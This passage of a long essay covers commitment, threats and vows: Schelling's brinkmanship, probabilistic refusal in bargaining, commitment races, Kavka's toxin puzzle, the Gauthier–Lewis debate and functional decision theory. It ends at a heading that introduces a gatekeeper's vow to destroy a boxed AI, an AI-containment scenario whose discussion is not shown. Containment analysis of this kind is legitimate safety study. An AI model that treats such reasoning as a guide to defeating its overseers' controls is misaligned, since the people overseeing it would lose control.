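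If the organizer commits to the large stage, the band comes and she gets 2. If she commits to the small stage, the band plays elsewhere and she still gets 2. She also gets 2 if she makes no commitment, because the band knows she will save money with the small stage and plays elsewhere. But if she commits to tossing a coin after the band has decided, the band expects 2 from the festival and 1.5 from playing elsewhere, so it comes, and she expects 2.5. She can raise the chance of a small stage to just under 60% and the band will still come, which gives her almost 2.6.

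No fixed choice does as well for her. If the coin then requires the large stage, she will wish she could use the small one, but the arrangement works only if she can't. She expects to use the small stage about half the time, and she still keeps her word when she uses it.

### Leaving the decision to chance

The fishing country needs a way to make an 11% chance believable. Schelling argued that it usually isn't enough for someone to say they *may* carry out a threat, because they are admitting that the decision is still theirs. Since seizing the boat would leave the country 50 worse off, the skipper will expect the coastguard to let him go.

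The threatener can put the final decision partly outside their own control. In one of Schelling's examples, two people are in a boat, and one threatens to tip it over and drown them both unless the other rows. The other doesn't believe it. But if the first person starts rocking the boat, it may tip over even if they don't want it to, so the other has a good reason to row. A driver whose hitchhiker has pulled a gun can accelerate until a crash becomes likely and demand that the hitchhiker throw the gun out of the window. If every speed were either perfectly safe or certainly fatal, the driver would have no usable threat.

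Schelling was writing during the Cold War, thinking mainly of nuclear weapons. A government could hardly convince anyone that it would choose to destroy itself over a minor provocation. But it could send troops into a limited war, knowing that limited wars sometimes get out of hand. An opponent who trusted both governments to be careful might still fear a false alarm, a panic or a misunderstanding. Schelling defined brinkmanship as deliberately creating such a risk. He compared the brink to a slope that gets steeper, where someone may slip despite their best efforts and drag down the person roped to them.

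Threatening a risk of war instead of certain war limits the damage if the opponent goes ahead anyway. A government that has threatened certain war must then either fight or show that its threat was empty. If it has instead created a one in 20 chance of war, it has a 95% chance of avoiding war. Just as surviving a round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe, avoiding war this way doesn't discredit the threat, because the government left the outcome to chance and didn't choose to back down.

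The odds must be chosen especially carefully when a threat is meant to make someone stop doing something, because the danger begins before the other side has had time to comply. Schelling imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a war if a certain number comes up. Its owner can't switch it off until the opponent gives in. If the daily risk is 1% and the opponent needs three days to withdraw, the chance of war is about 3%. If the daily risk is 30%, the chance is about 66%, and starting the box would probably be reckless.

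A threat that was certain to be carried out would be worse in all these cases, so the possibility of not carrying it out is valuable. But the person rocking the boat hasn't broken any commitment if it stays upright, because staying upright was always a possible result of what they committed to.

### Refusing an unfair offer some of the time

Chance can also help the person who receives a demand. Suppose two people can divide $10 if they agree how, and otherwise get nothing. One demands $6 and says it is her final offer. The other thinks $5 each would be fair. If he accepts, he gets $4, but people who expect him to accept have good reason to demand $6 or more. If he always refuses, he gets nothing from anyone who demands more than $5.

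In an online comment, Yudkowsky proposed something in between. The responder accepts a demand for $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The person who makes the demand then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5, so she would have done better to ask for $5. The same reasoning gives a limit for every demand:

| Demand | Accept with a probability just below | Responder's average | Average amount lost |
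|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Always accept | $5.00 | $0 |
| $6 | 83% | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $7 | 71% | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $9 | 56% | $0.56 | $4.44 |

This is a fractional threat, like the one that might protect the fishing border. A proposer who demands $6 instead of $5 gains $1 if the responder accepts and loses $5 if the responder refuses. Schelling's formula for the smallest effective threat therefore gives a chance of refusal of 1/(1 + 5), or one sixth, the same chance that Yudkowsky's rule requires.

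If the proposer knows the rule and wants only money, she asks for $5 and the responder never has to refuse. The rule does better than a flat refusal when something goes wrong, such as when the proposer believes she deserves $6 because she did more of the work. A responder who always refuses unfair demands would then lose the whole deal, but one who follows the rule still has a five-in-six chance of making it.

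The rule requires an estimate of what is fair, which may be hard to make. The proposer in this example might be right that she did more of the work. If the responder revises his estimate whenever someone insists, people can profit by pretending to have high standards, but if he never revises it, he will keep rejecting reasonable offers. Small disagreements can also add up in a complicated negotiation. If a contract has ten clauses, each with a one in six chance of being refused, and a single refusal ends the negotiation, the parties will sign it only about 16% of the time.

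Another objection is that the proposer may not respond to incentives as the rule assumes. If she bound herself to demand $6 before she knew how the responder would behave, the chance that he will refuse can't change her demand. He then averages $3.33 when he could have had $4 by accepting. His policy is still useful if it discourages others from binding themselves this way, but in a single encounter with someone already bound, it only loses him money.

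The responder also needs to be believed. After a demand for $6, he would rather take $4 than nothing, so he would find it hard to refuse even if the die roll required it. Observers also can't tell from one refusal whether he was following the rule or had lost his temper. Rolling the die in public and letting a third party enforce the result would solve both problems, but few people negotiate like that. Without such a device, the rule depends on whether someone can rationally stick to a resolution after the reason for making it has gone.

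### When commitment and randomization go together

The festival organizer needed both a commitment and a lottery to get her best result, while the supermarket in the entry game needed only a commitment. Kamenica and Lin (2025), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, study a large class of situations in which a sender who knows something wants to influence what a receiver does. They prove that, for almost all payoffs, the sender benefits from being able to commit if and only if his best commitment involves randomizing.

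Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict a defendant. Before the prosecutor investigates, both think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the prosecutor can say whatever he likes after the investigation, he will always report guilt, so the judge learns nothing and acquits.

Suppose the prosecutor can instead commit in advance to a rule for what he will report. If the rule is to tell the truth, the judge believes him, and the chance of a conviction is 30%. He can do better with a rule to report guilt whenever the defendant is guilty and three times out of seven when the defendant is innocent. Of 100 ways the case might turn out, the defendant is guilty in 30 and innocent in 70. The prosecutor reports guilt in all of those 30 and in 30 of the other 70. A report of guilt is then right half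 the time, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so the chance of a conviction rises to 60%.

The theorem holds because a temptation to depart from a fixed rule is also an opportunity to improve it. Under the honest rule, for example, the prosecutor would like to report guilt when the defendant is innocent. He can change the rule so that he sometimes does, as long as this is rare enough that the judge still convicts. So if a rule without lotteries is the best he can do, he must never be able to gain by sending another of his messages instead. He would then follow the rule without being bound to it, so the commitment adds nothing.

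In the other direction, suppose a sender can do as well without commitment as with it. Without commitment, he would mix two messages in the same case only if he didn't mind which response he got. For almost all payoffs, nobody is exactly indifferent between two actions, so he would mix only if both messages led to the same response. He could then always send just one of them, so he doesn't need the lottery either.

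This comes close to the LessWrong player's claim, since the prosecutor's commitment serves him best when it allows him to mislead the judge sometimes. But the false reports are part of what he committed to. If he reported every innocent defendant as guilty, he would violate his commitment, and a judge who expected this would stop convicting.

The "if and only if" is also consistent with commitment having value without a lottery. A prosecutor legally required to use a fixed rule would still gain from committing to honesty, because a 30% chance of conviction is better than none. The two benefits can also differ in size. Kamenica and Lin construct cases in which commitment is worth a lot and randomization hardly anything, and others in which the reverse is true.

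In another of their examples, a school gives grades that employers use to decide whom to hire. The school can get the effect of a lottery without rolling dice by letting grades depend on things that neither it nor employers care about, such as a student's handwriting. A grading scheme is unfair, in their sense, if students who are the same in every relevant way can get different grades. The theorem implies that if a school benefits from committing to a limit on average grades, its ideal scheme would be unfair. This doesn't prove that the school grades unfairly, since it may be able to commit only to the average. The school may also have a different reason for the limit, such as stopping teachers from giving high grades to avoid complaints.

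Some senders don't need commitment. If the chance of guilt were 70% at the start, the judge would convict without hearing anything useful, and the prosecutor would get the verdict he wanted. Kamenica and Lin calculate that commitment has no value for about a quarter of all combinations of preferences when the receiver has two possible actions and there are many possible states of the world. With three actions, the share falls to one in 27.

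The theorem covers communication because everyone's payoff depends only on the facts and on what the receiver does, not on the message itself. A threat is different, because carrying it out affects both parties directly. The supermarket couldn't have earned more by adding a lottery to its contract, so commitment can be valuable there without randomization. So the theorem can't show that a threat or a vow to act needs an element of chance.

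### When both sides make vows

So far only one side has committed itself. Suppose two sisters inherit $10,000 and have to agree on how to divide it before either can have any. Each writes to the family lawyer, irrevocably refusing to accept less than $6,000, without knowing that the other is doing the same. Either letter might have worked if the other sister had learned of it before sending her own, but together they rule out any agreement, so neither sister gets any money.

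The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo calls this kind of situation a "commitment race". A vow can influence another person only if they learn of it before they have bound themselves, so each side wants to commit early. But the earlier the sisters write, the less they know about each other and the less time they have had to think. Their vows may clash even if both sisters mean well. Each might vow only to reject an unfair division, but they might disagree about what is fair because one of them spent years looking after their parents.

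Yudkowsky replied that racing to commit first is worthwhile only against someone who gives in to anyone who looks committed. A sister known to refuse some unfair demands at random would remove the advantage of writing first. This helps if the other sister considers the possible refusal before she posts her letter, but not if she refuses to think about it for fear of weakening her position.

Once the letters are in the post, both sisters can benefit if the vows may fail, because they are less likely to end up with nothing. Suppose each vow independently has a probability *q* of holding. Deadlock occurs only if both hold, which has probability *q*². The chance of deadlock is therefore 81% when each vow is 90% reliable and 25% when each is 50% reliable.

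But people may also be more tempted to make weak vows. The economist Vincent Crawford analysed this problem in 1982, and Dutta works through a simpler version of his model in *Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (2011). Two people demand shares of a sum at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each learns how much it would cost them to back down. In Dutta's version, backing down costs either nothing or too much to consider, and each person knows only their own cost when deciding whether to do it.

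Suppose the sum is $10 and there is a 20% chance that each person will be unable to back down. If both demand $5, both get it. If one demands $6 while the other demands $5, there are four possibilities:

| Who turns out to be bound | Chance | Person who demanded $6 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither, so they split the difference | 64% | $5.50 |
| Only the one who demanded $6 | 16% | $6 |
| Only the one who demanded $5 | 16% | $5 |
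| Both | 4% | $0 |

The higher demand is worth making because it yields $5.28 on average. But the other person can reason the same way, and if both demand $6, each gets an average of $4.80. The demands are tempting because it is unlikely that both people will be unable to back down. Dutta shows that when the chance of being bound is below 50%, every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement.

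If the chance is 90%, demanding $6 against $5 would cause deadlock 81% of the time, so both people can settle for $5. Strong vows can therefore prevent deadlock by making a higher demand too risky. But they don't guarantee this, because the model also has an equilibrium in which both people demand $9.50 and get nothing 81% of the time. With weak vows, the loss is much smaller, but the bargainers can't avoid it.

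Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) reach a more pessimistic result in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*. In their model, each side can pay a small amount to attempt a commitment. If attempts never fail, one possible outcome is that one side commits and takes everything, because a rival who expects this has no reason to pay to attempt her own. If attempts can fail, the only outcome that survives their analysis is that both sides attempt to commit, and conflict occurs with probability *q*², the chance that both attempts succeed.

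As a simplified example, suppose two people are bargaining over $10 and will split it equally if neither is bound by a vow. One vows to take the whole $10, and his vow is 90% reliable. If it holds, his rival gets nothing whatever she does. If it fails, she gets $5 without a vow of her own and an average of $9.50 with an equally reliable one. Making the vow therefore raises her expected payoff from $0.50 to $0.95, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than $0.45. She has a reason to make it only because his vow has a 10% chance of failing. When both make vows, they average $0.95 each, although they could have had $5 each by making none.

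Dutta questions what failure means in this model. We can easily imagine someone who can't back down, but it is harder to see what would force a person to give in whatever the other side did. Someone who is merely free to give in would rather hold out if she expected the other to yield. In a preliminary analysis, he lets the cost of backing down take any value within a range and assumes that both people learn both costs almost exactly before the final decision. In that analysis, disagreement can't occur in equilibrium if they face the same cost.

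In that version, an extreme demand has the extra drawback of strengthening the other side's vow. If a bargainer demands $9, his opponent would gain at most $1 by giving in, so even a small cost of backing down will make her hold out. If he demands $6, she could gain $4 by giving in, so it would take a much larger cost to stop her. Whether unreliable vows lead to conflict seems to depend heavily on how they fail, which the sisters might not know when they write their letters.

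People may also be less aggressive than these models assume. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlass and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which some responders could commit before receiving an offer. This gave them the same incentives as someone making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. They took advantage of their position, but less than theory predicts, and they asked for less than the people who made such offers.

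Commitments can also lapse during a negotiation. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models two bargainers who begin with incompatible commitments that lapse at random. They agree as soon as one commitment lapses and get nothing until then. Each would prefer the other's to lapse first. If each commitment has a 10% chance of lapsing on any day, they wait about five days on average. If the chance is 50%, they wait little more than one. The model also predicts more equal terms when commitments lapse faster.

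## Can one rationally resolve to do what one will have no reason to do?

The bargaining models assume that people can make vows, and the question is whether the vows will hold. Some philosophers doubt that a rational person can sincerely resolve to keep a vow, rather than just say the words, if she can see that she will have no reason to keep it when the time comes. This might seem to help the LessWrong player, because a rational person who vowed never to give in would have to expect to give in.

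### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined an eccentric billionaire who offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check whether she has the intention. If she does, the money will be in her account by ten tomorrow morning, hours before she is supposed to drink the toxin. She is then free to change her mind and keep the million.

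She can't win the million by planning to form the intention, collect the money and leave the toxin alone. If that is her plan at midnight, she doesn't intend to drink, and the scanner will show it. A million dollars is worth a day's illness, but drinking the toxin can't get her the money, because by tomorrow afternoon she will either have it already or not. She will then have a good reason not to drink and no reason to do it. Nor can she form the intention tonight while planning to drop it after midnight, because someone who plans to change her mind doesn't intend to drink and at most intends to form that intention.

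She could solve the problem by giving herself another reason to drink, but the billionaire's terms forbid this. She can't sign a contract to donate everything she owns to her least favourite political party if she doesn't drink, or hire a hitman to kill her if she doesn't. The terms also forbid hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts. As midnight approaches, she can only grit her teeth and tell herself repeatedly that she will drink the toxin.

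Kavka thought that this wouldn't work, because he saw an intention as a disposition to act, based on reasons for acting, rather than an order that people give themselves. If the billionaire offered her a million dollars to believe that there was an elephant in her kitchen, she would have an excellent reason to want the belief, but she still couldn't acquire it by trying. Kavka argued that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, a later paper on the puzzle, it is widely but not universally agreed that ordinary rational people couldn't form the intention just by making a decision. Mele, in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, thinks the puzzle raises hard questions about what intending is, as well as about when it is rational.

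The scanner doesn't have to be perfect. Wapner (2024) analyses a version with a fallible lie detector, and cites estimates that present methods are right about 70% to 80% of the time. Suppose the detector is right 75% of the time, whether people are lying or telling the truth. Someone who sincerely intends to drink has a 75% chance of getting the money, and someone who only claims to has a 25% chance. Sincerity is still worth an extra $500,000 on average, far more than most people would pay to avoid a day's illness. But a bluffer can expect $250,000 on average without getting ill, whereas she would get nothing if the scanner were perfect.

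The puzzle counts against the player's claim. On Kavka's view, a person who expects not to drink the toxin has no intention to drink it, not even an unreliable one, so she doesn't get the money. Expecting to break the resolution makes it worthless here, and someone who could resolve to drink without any thought of backing out would profit.

### Intending to retaliate

Kavka (1978) had already raised the same difficulty for threats in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, which considers a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate. It can't bluff, because its rival would probably find out through leaks or spies. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would punish the leaders responsible and stop them from dominating the world. But it would also kill many millions of innocent people, which Kavka took to be a conclusive moral reason against retaliating.

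Suppose an attack would kill 50 million people and retaliation would kill another 50 million. Without the intention to retaliate, the chance of an attack is 10%, so the expected number of deaths is 5 million. With the intention, the chance falls to 1%, so the expected number is 1% of 100 million, or 1 million. Forming the intention saves 4 million lives on average, although carrying it out could only add to the deaths.

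Kavka drew three paradoxical conclusions about such cases. It can be right to intend something that it would be wrong to do, because the intention has effects of its own. But a rational and morally good person can't form this intention, because she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. So it can be right for her to try to corrupt herself, for example through re-education that leaves her caring more about revenge than about innocent lives.

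One might object that a good person who tried to corrupt herself would probably fail, so she would do better to bluff. Kavka replied that she could do both, and go on bluffing if the re-education didn't work. If the attack would be terrible enough, even a small increase in the chance of preventing it would justify the attempt. He also pointed out that some leaders may already be vengeful enough to retaliate. His argument implies that they shouldn't try to become better people if this would weaken the deterrent.

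A vengeful leader can easily form the intention to retaliate, because revenge gives him a reason to, but he may not count as rational. Kroon, in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, sets out the argument that no rational person could be willing to retaliate uselessly. The argument can rest on the idea that a rational person cares above all about survival, or that no rational person could aim at senseless and destructive revenge. The second idea depends on a demanding notion of rationality. If being rational just means pursuing one's aims effectively, whatever they are, a leader who wants revenge more than anything else can rationally resolve to take it.

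### If the plan is rational, is the act?

David Gauthier rejected Kavka's conclusion. In a 1984 paper on deterrence, he argued that if it is rational to form an intention to retaliate, it is also rational to carry it out, even though the act would be irrational in any other context. On this view, the nation can intend to retaliate because it can expect to have a reason to do so, namely that retaliation belongs to the best plan it could have adopted.

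David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, sided with Kavka. Gauthier had claimed that nobody could consistently accept a policy of deterrence and reject the acts it required. Lewis saw no inconsistency, because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate acts. The first can be right even if the second is wrong, though he thought it sad that the first might cause the second. He judged the people who stand ready to launch the missiles in the same way. They have done right by protecting their country and would do wrong if deterrence failed, and he saw no need for a single verdict on them.

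Lewis saw a point in Gauthier's favour. If an intention is partly a desire, someone who gives himself the intention to retaliate must also give himself a desire to retaliate, and retaliating would satisfy that desire. But Lewis added that retaliating would be rational only in a minimal sense if the new desire clashed with everything else the person wants.

Edward McClennen defended sticking to plans more generally in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, where he contrasted "sophisticated" with "resolute" choosers. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want later and rules out any plan she wouldn't carry out. In Ulysses' place, she would have herself tied to the mast. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and then follows it because it is her plan, so she could sail past the Sirens without ropes. McClennen argued that resolute people do better by their own standards,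 because they don't have to spend resources on binding themselves or give up plans they can't enforce.

Ten years after his paper on deterrence, Gauthier (1994) made a similar point about the toxin in *Assure and Threaten*. He imagined that just before midnight you could have yourself strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth that would release the toxin in the morning. If the donor accepted this as evidence of your intention, a miserable night and a day's illness would be worth enduring for a million dollars. Gauthier argued that it must be even better to make up your mind to drink the toxin and skip the night on the couch, and he thought it mad not to be the sort of person who would drink it.

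This argument shows that it would be useful to be such a person, which Kavka and Lewis could accept. It doesn't show that drinking the toxin makes sense once you have been paid. The couch works because it leaves you nothing to decide in the morning, but if you have only made up your mind, you still have to decide whether to drink.

Michael Bratman took a position between these views. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argued that plans have some authority because people have limited time and need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Someone who has decided to take the 9.15 train would get very little done if she reconsidered every few minutes. But he didn't think this authority extended to drinking the toxin. In later work, he suggested that people should ask whether, once the plan was complete, they would regret sticking to it. A smoker who refuses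 a cigarette at a party will probably be glad the next morning, but someone who drinks the toxin will spend the next day ill and wishing she hadn't, because she would have had the million dollars anyway.

Bratman's test gives a vow some protection against passing temptations, but not if its maker will still think, long afterwards, that keeping it was a mistake. A nation that retaliated would be in that position if anyone survived to regret the decision.

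### Kept promises and failed threats

By 1994, Gauthier no longer thought it rational to carry out most threats that had failed, though he still thought it rational to drink the toxin.

He adapted an example from Hume. Two farmers would both do better if they helped each other with the harvest. The first farmer's crops are ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. The neighbour will help only if she believes that he will help her in return, and she is good at spotting lies. But the first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so once his own crops are in, helping her will only take up his time. If he always does whatever is best for him from that moment on, he can't sincerely promise to help, and both will have to harvest alone.

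Gauthier's solution was to compare keeping the promise with never having made it. If the farmer keeps his word, he does worse than if he took the help and left for Florida, but better than if he had made no promise and harvested alone. So Gauthier considered it rational for the farmer to keep his promise.

A threat that has failed doesn't pass this test. Suppose two neighbours share a lane that costs 6 a year to maintain and is worth 10 to each of them. One wants to stop paying her half, knowing that the other would rather maintain the lane alone, for a net benefit of 4, than do without it. He threatens to let the lane decay if she does. If she stops anyway and he carries out the threat, he gets 0. He could have had 4 if he had never made the threat, and he can still have 4 if he drops it.

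With numbers that Gauthier used for a variant of the harvest, the two cases look like this:

| | Never made the commitment | Keeps it | Breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to help, after receiving help | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Threat to abandon the lane, after it has failed | 4 | 0 | 4 |

In both rows, the farmer would be better off breaking the commitment. But when he keeps his promise, he is carrying out a plan that has worked, whereas when he abandons the lane, he is carrying out one that he now knows was a mistake. Gauthier had previously thought that a person who made a threat that was a good bet at the time should carry it out even if it failed. He now thought that this ignored what the person had learned from the failure.

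The test also allows people to break promises that they should never have made. If someone promises to meet a friend and then realises that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview, she would have done better not to promise, so she needn't keep her word. But she can't back out just because she could have got a better deal. If she offers $100 for something that is worth more than that to her, she still gains by buying it and should pay in full, even if the seller would have accepted $50.

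However, the test can prevent people from making useful promises. Suppose there is a 20% chance that returning the neighbour's help will leave the farmer with 0 instead of 8. A promise to help in any event is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to him on average, compared with 5 for harvesting alone. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise leaves him worse off than if he had never made it, so under Gauthier's test he wouldn't keep it. The most he can sincerely promise is to help if he is lucky. That isn't enough for the neighbour, who gets 10 if he returns her help, 0 if he doesn't and 9 if she never helps him. Helping him would give her an average of 8 instead of a certain 9.

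Gauthier's answer was to judge policies as well as single promises and threats. A company that always retaliates when competitors cut their prices may lose money on one occasion but still be better off than if it had never had the policy. He thought it rational for such a company to retaliate even when this brings no future advantage, because it is following a policy that has benefited it. But he excluded "apocalyptic" threats, which would bring disaster on whoever carried them out. No benefit from the rest of the policy could make up for such a loss, so a rational person couldn't sincerely make the threat.

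This solution isn't much use in a one-shot decision. If someone makes only one threat and it fails, she has no earlier successes to make up for the loss from carrying it out. So on Gauthier's later view, a rational person can sincerely make a one-time promise that will leave her better off, but not a one-time threat if carrying it out would leave her worse off. The supermarket in the entry game couldn't rely on resolve and would need its contract.

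Derek Parfit (2001) thought that even this conceded too much to plans. He argued that it could be in our interests to have a disposition, and rational to cause ourselves to have it, but still irrational to act on it. He pointed out that a disposition to carry out threats, or to ignore other people's, might be as useful as a disposition to keep promises. If usefulness were enough to make acting on a disposition rational, carrying out a disastrous threat could be rational too. Gauthier avoids that conclusion by comparing carrying out the threat with never having made it, but this means giving up some threats that would have been worth making.

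### Can people release themselves?

A different argument applies even to vows that people have a reason to keep. If a runner promises a friend that she will run every morning, the friend can release her from the promise, but if she promises only herself, she can release herself. Thomas Hobbes made this point in *Leviathan* (1651) when he argued that a ruler isn't subject to his own laws, because "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound".

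Recent defenders of promises to oneself reply that a person can have an obligation even if she is able to cancel it. Daniel Muñoz argued in 2020 that the power to release oneself is coherent. In 2021, Janis Schaab argued that someone with this power can still break a promise to herself, even though she could always cancel it, because she may act against the promise without cancelling it. A runner who turns off her alarm and goes back to sleep without cancelling her promise to herself has broken it, just as she would have broken a promise to a friend who would gladly have released her if she had asked.

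These replies make sense of promises to oneself but don't make them reliable. If the runner can cancel her promise whenever it becomes inconvenient, it does little to get her running on a cold morning. It gives other people even less assurance, because they can't see whether she has released herself. Kavka mentioned that a promise to oneself might help with the toxin, but only for "strange people" who take pride in never releasing themselves. Such a person would have a reason to drink it, since she would be protecting something she values.

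A promise to someone else is harder to cancel, particularly if that person would refuse to release her. Such a promise was one of the arrangements the billionaire didn't allow, presumably because it would have worked.

### Predicting one's own decision

The player's claim also assumes that people can predict whether they will keep their vows. The philosopher Isaac Levi denied that people can assign probabilities to their own options while still deciding between them. He thought that while someone is deciding whether to drink the toxin, she can't coherently think there is a 5% chance that she will. If he is right, "I expect to violate it occasionally" is an odd thing to think while deciding whether to violate a vow.

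One argument for this view is that we can often measure how likely someone thinks an event is by the odds at which she would bet on it, but this doesn't work for her own decision to drink the toxin. Suppose a day's illness is as bad for her as losing $10,000, and she is offered a free bet that pays $20,000 if she drinks. She should take the bet and drink, however unlikely she thought drinking was before. If the bet paid only $100, it wouldn't change her decision. Her response depends on the size of the prize, so it doesn't measure how likely she thought she was to drink.

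Wlodek Rabinowicz has replied to arguments of this kind, as has Alan Hájek in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). The example seems to show that bets are a poor way to measure this probability, not that the probability doesn't exist. A thermometer that heated the soup would measure its temperature badly, but the soup would still have a temperature. People also seem to predict their decisions all the time. Someone who has ordered the same curry on her last 20 visits to a restaurant can read the menu with an open mind and still be fairly sure what she will order.

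Even if Levi was right, a person making a vow isn't usually in the situation he described. In January, she can estimate how likely she is to go to the gym in June, because she won't make June's decision until June. The difficulty arises if she regards her January vow as settling the matter and also gives herself a one in three chance of failing. Many people seem to do this. They may be treating the vow as something that improves their chances, as a training programme might, rather than as a final decision.

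It is also coherent to be certain that one will keep a vow. Someone may be sure that she will never hit her children and still be able to do it. She might not even deliberate about it, but her resolve may be the reason she doesn't.

### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Some newer theories try to remove the problem by changing what a rational person chooses. They are easiest to understand with an example from Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, now known as Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller's car has broken down in the desert, and the only other driver will rescue him if he promises a reward. He can't pay until they reach town, and he can't lie convincingly. Once he is safe, paying will do him no good, so if he always acts in his own interests, he can't convince the driver that he will pay.

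Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who presented functional decision theory in a 2017 paper, gave the case some numbers. The traveller would have to pay $1,000, dying in the desert would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000, and the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Suppose this means that her prediction of whether he will pay is right 99% of the time, and that she gives him a lift only if she predicts that he will. His prospects then depend on his policy:

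| Traveller's policy | Chance of a lift | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always pays | 99% | $10,990 |
| Pays nine times out of ten | 89.2% | $108,891 |
| Never pays | 1% | $990,000 |

The traveller does best if he always pays. He then has a 1% chance of dying in the desert, which is an expected loss of $10,000, and a 99% chance of paying $1,000. A 10% chance of breaking his word would, on average, save him about $100 and cost him about $98,000. The player's claim fails here because the promise is valuable only insofar as the driver predicts that he will keep it, and any chance that he won't makes it less valuable. The driver doesn't need to be very accurate, since always paying is better than never paying whenever her predictions are right more than about 50.03% of the time.

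According to the main theories of rational choice, however, he should not pay once he reaches town. In causal decision theory, the rational act is the one with the best effects, and paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. In evidential decision theory, the rational act is the one that would be the best news about how things will turn out. But the traveller already knows he is safe, so paying brings no good news either. If he follows either theory and the driver knows it, she will probably leave him in the desert.

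According to functional decision theory, the traveller should pay. The theory treats his decision as the result of a procedure, a bit like a calculation, and the right decision is the result that would be best given everything that depends on the procedure. Two calculators on different continents will both show 391 when someone enters 17 × 23, although neither affects the other. Similarly, if the driver makes her prediction by working out how the traveller will reason in town, her prediction and his decision depend on the same reasoning, so she will have foreseen it if he decides to keep the money.

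Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, gives the same answer for a different reason. The agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation, even after it has learned more. In town, the traveller would therefore disregard the fact that he is already safe and do what he would have wanted himself to do while still in the desert.

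These theories can dissolve the toxin puzzle in much the same way. If the scanner can detect the intention only in people who will go on to drink, then drinking is part of the policy that wins the million, so a person who chooses by policy has a reason to drink and can therefore intend to. But this depends on the scanner. If it reads tonight's state of mind, and some people sincerely intend to drink but wake up with different priorities, the link between tonight's reading and tomorrow's choice is weaker. Similarly, if the driver decides whom to rescue by looking at their shoes, the traveller's reasoning doesn't influence her, and under functional decision theory he should keep his $1,000.

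Parfit and Lewis would probably not have been convinced. They could agree that the traveller should want to be someone who pays, but still say that paying is a mistake once he is in town. On this view, the driver rewards a useful kind of irrationality. Defenders of functional decision theory answer that it is strange to call a way of choosing irrational when the people who use it predictably do better. Gauthier and Lewis had nearly the same disagreement about deterrence, so the newer theories have partly shifted the old problem to whether rationality applies to policies or to single acts.

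They also bring back the threats that Gauthier gave up. Suppose a threat has a 99% chance of working, in which case the agent gains 10, and a 1% chance of failing, in which case the agent would lose 500 by carrying it out. In advance, the threat is worth 9.9 − 5 = 4.9 on average. An agent that sticks to the policy that looked best beforehand would make the threat and, if it failed, carry it out and lose 500. On Gauthier's later view, the agent should back down if the threat fails, so it couldn't sincerely have made the threat. Two agents that stick to their policies can also rule out any agreement, as the sisters did with their letters to the lawyer.

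People also cannot adopt one of these theories at midnight just because a billionaire would pay them to. They would have to become people who would drink the toxin the next day, and the puzzle was whether they could do that by deciding to.

### Formal and effective precommitment

If being predictable is enough, it may seem that the traveller needn't do anything in advance. The Alignment Forum wiki page *Pre-Commitment* distinguishes formal from effective precommitment. A formal precommitment is a specific step that others can recognise, such as making a public announcement, handing over a deposit or, for a computer program, rewriting its own code. Effective precommitment is the idea that in a deterministic universe, people are already committed to whatever they will do, so someone who knew enough about them could predict it.

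A traveller who will pay is effectively precommitted to paying, even if he has never thought about it, but in the same sense a traveller who will break his promise is effectively precommitted to breaking it. Effective precommitment is a fact about the person that a very good predictor could use. It isn't a precommitment in the ordinary sense, because it isn't a step that anybody takes.

The distinction matters because most people aren't good predictors. If the driver can read the traveller perfectly, his character is enough and a deposit adds nothing. But if she is only guessing, she may leave even a perfectly honest traveller behind, so he would do better to hand over his watch as security. The wiki page similarly separates a precommitment's two jobs. To influence a predictor, it has to be something she can read, but to bind its maker, it only has to be something he will follow through on.

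### When nothing remains to decide

Kavka noted that a nation whose threats nobody believes can hand the decision to people known to want revenge, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. If neither is available, a leader may have to rely on her future self. But Kavka thought that a pledge to retaliate wouldn't be enough, and that the leader would have to turn herself into someone willing to do it.

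If a nation builds a machine that will retaliate automatically, nobody has to change, and its leaders never have to form an intention that they would have conclusive reasons not to carry out. They only have to decide to switch the machine on, and they have a good reason to do that, because it will probably prevent an attack. Lewis therefore listed automatic retaliation among the ways to deter an enemy without paradox. The machine may still be a terrible idea, since a flock of birds could set it off, but this is an ordinary objection about risk.

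Brams and Kilgour applied the point to Gauthier's early defence of deterrence, which they thought made sense only if precommitments ensured that the threats would be carried out. Ulysses doesn't face the toxin puzzle either, because the ropes hold him whatever he thinks of his plan when he hears the singing. A forfeit leaves people a choice, but it gives them a reason to keep their word. If the woman with the toxin could have signed the contract with her least favourite political party, she could easily have intended to drink it.

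So the doubt about whether one can rationally resolve to do something pointless applies to vows, but not to every commitment. It applies most strongly to a vow supported only by the resolution itself. But it can also apply to a machine with an off switch. If the nation's leaders can still stop the retaliation in the ten minutes after an attack, they will face the decision they built the machine to avoid, and an enemy who knows about the switch may expect them to use it.

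## What does a gatekeeper's vow to destroy a boxed AI achieve?

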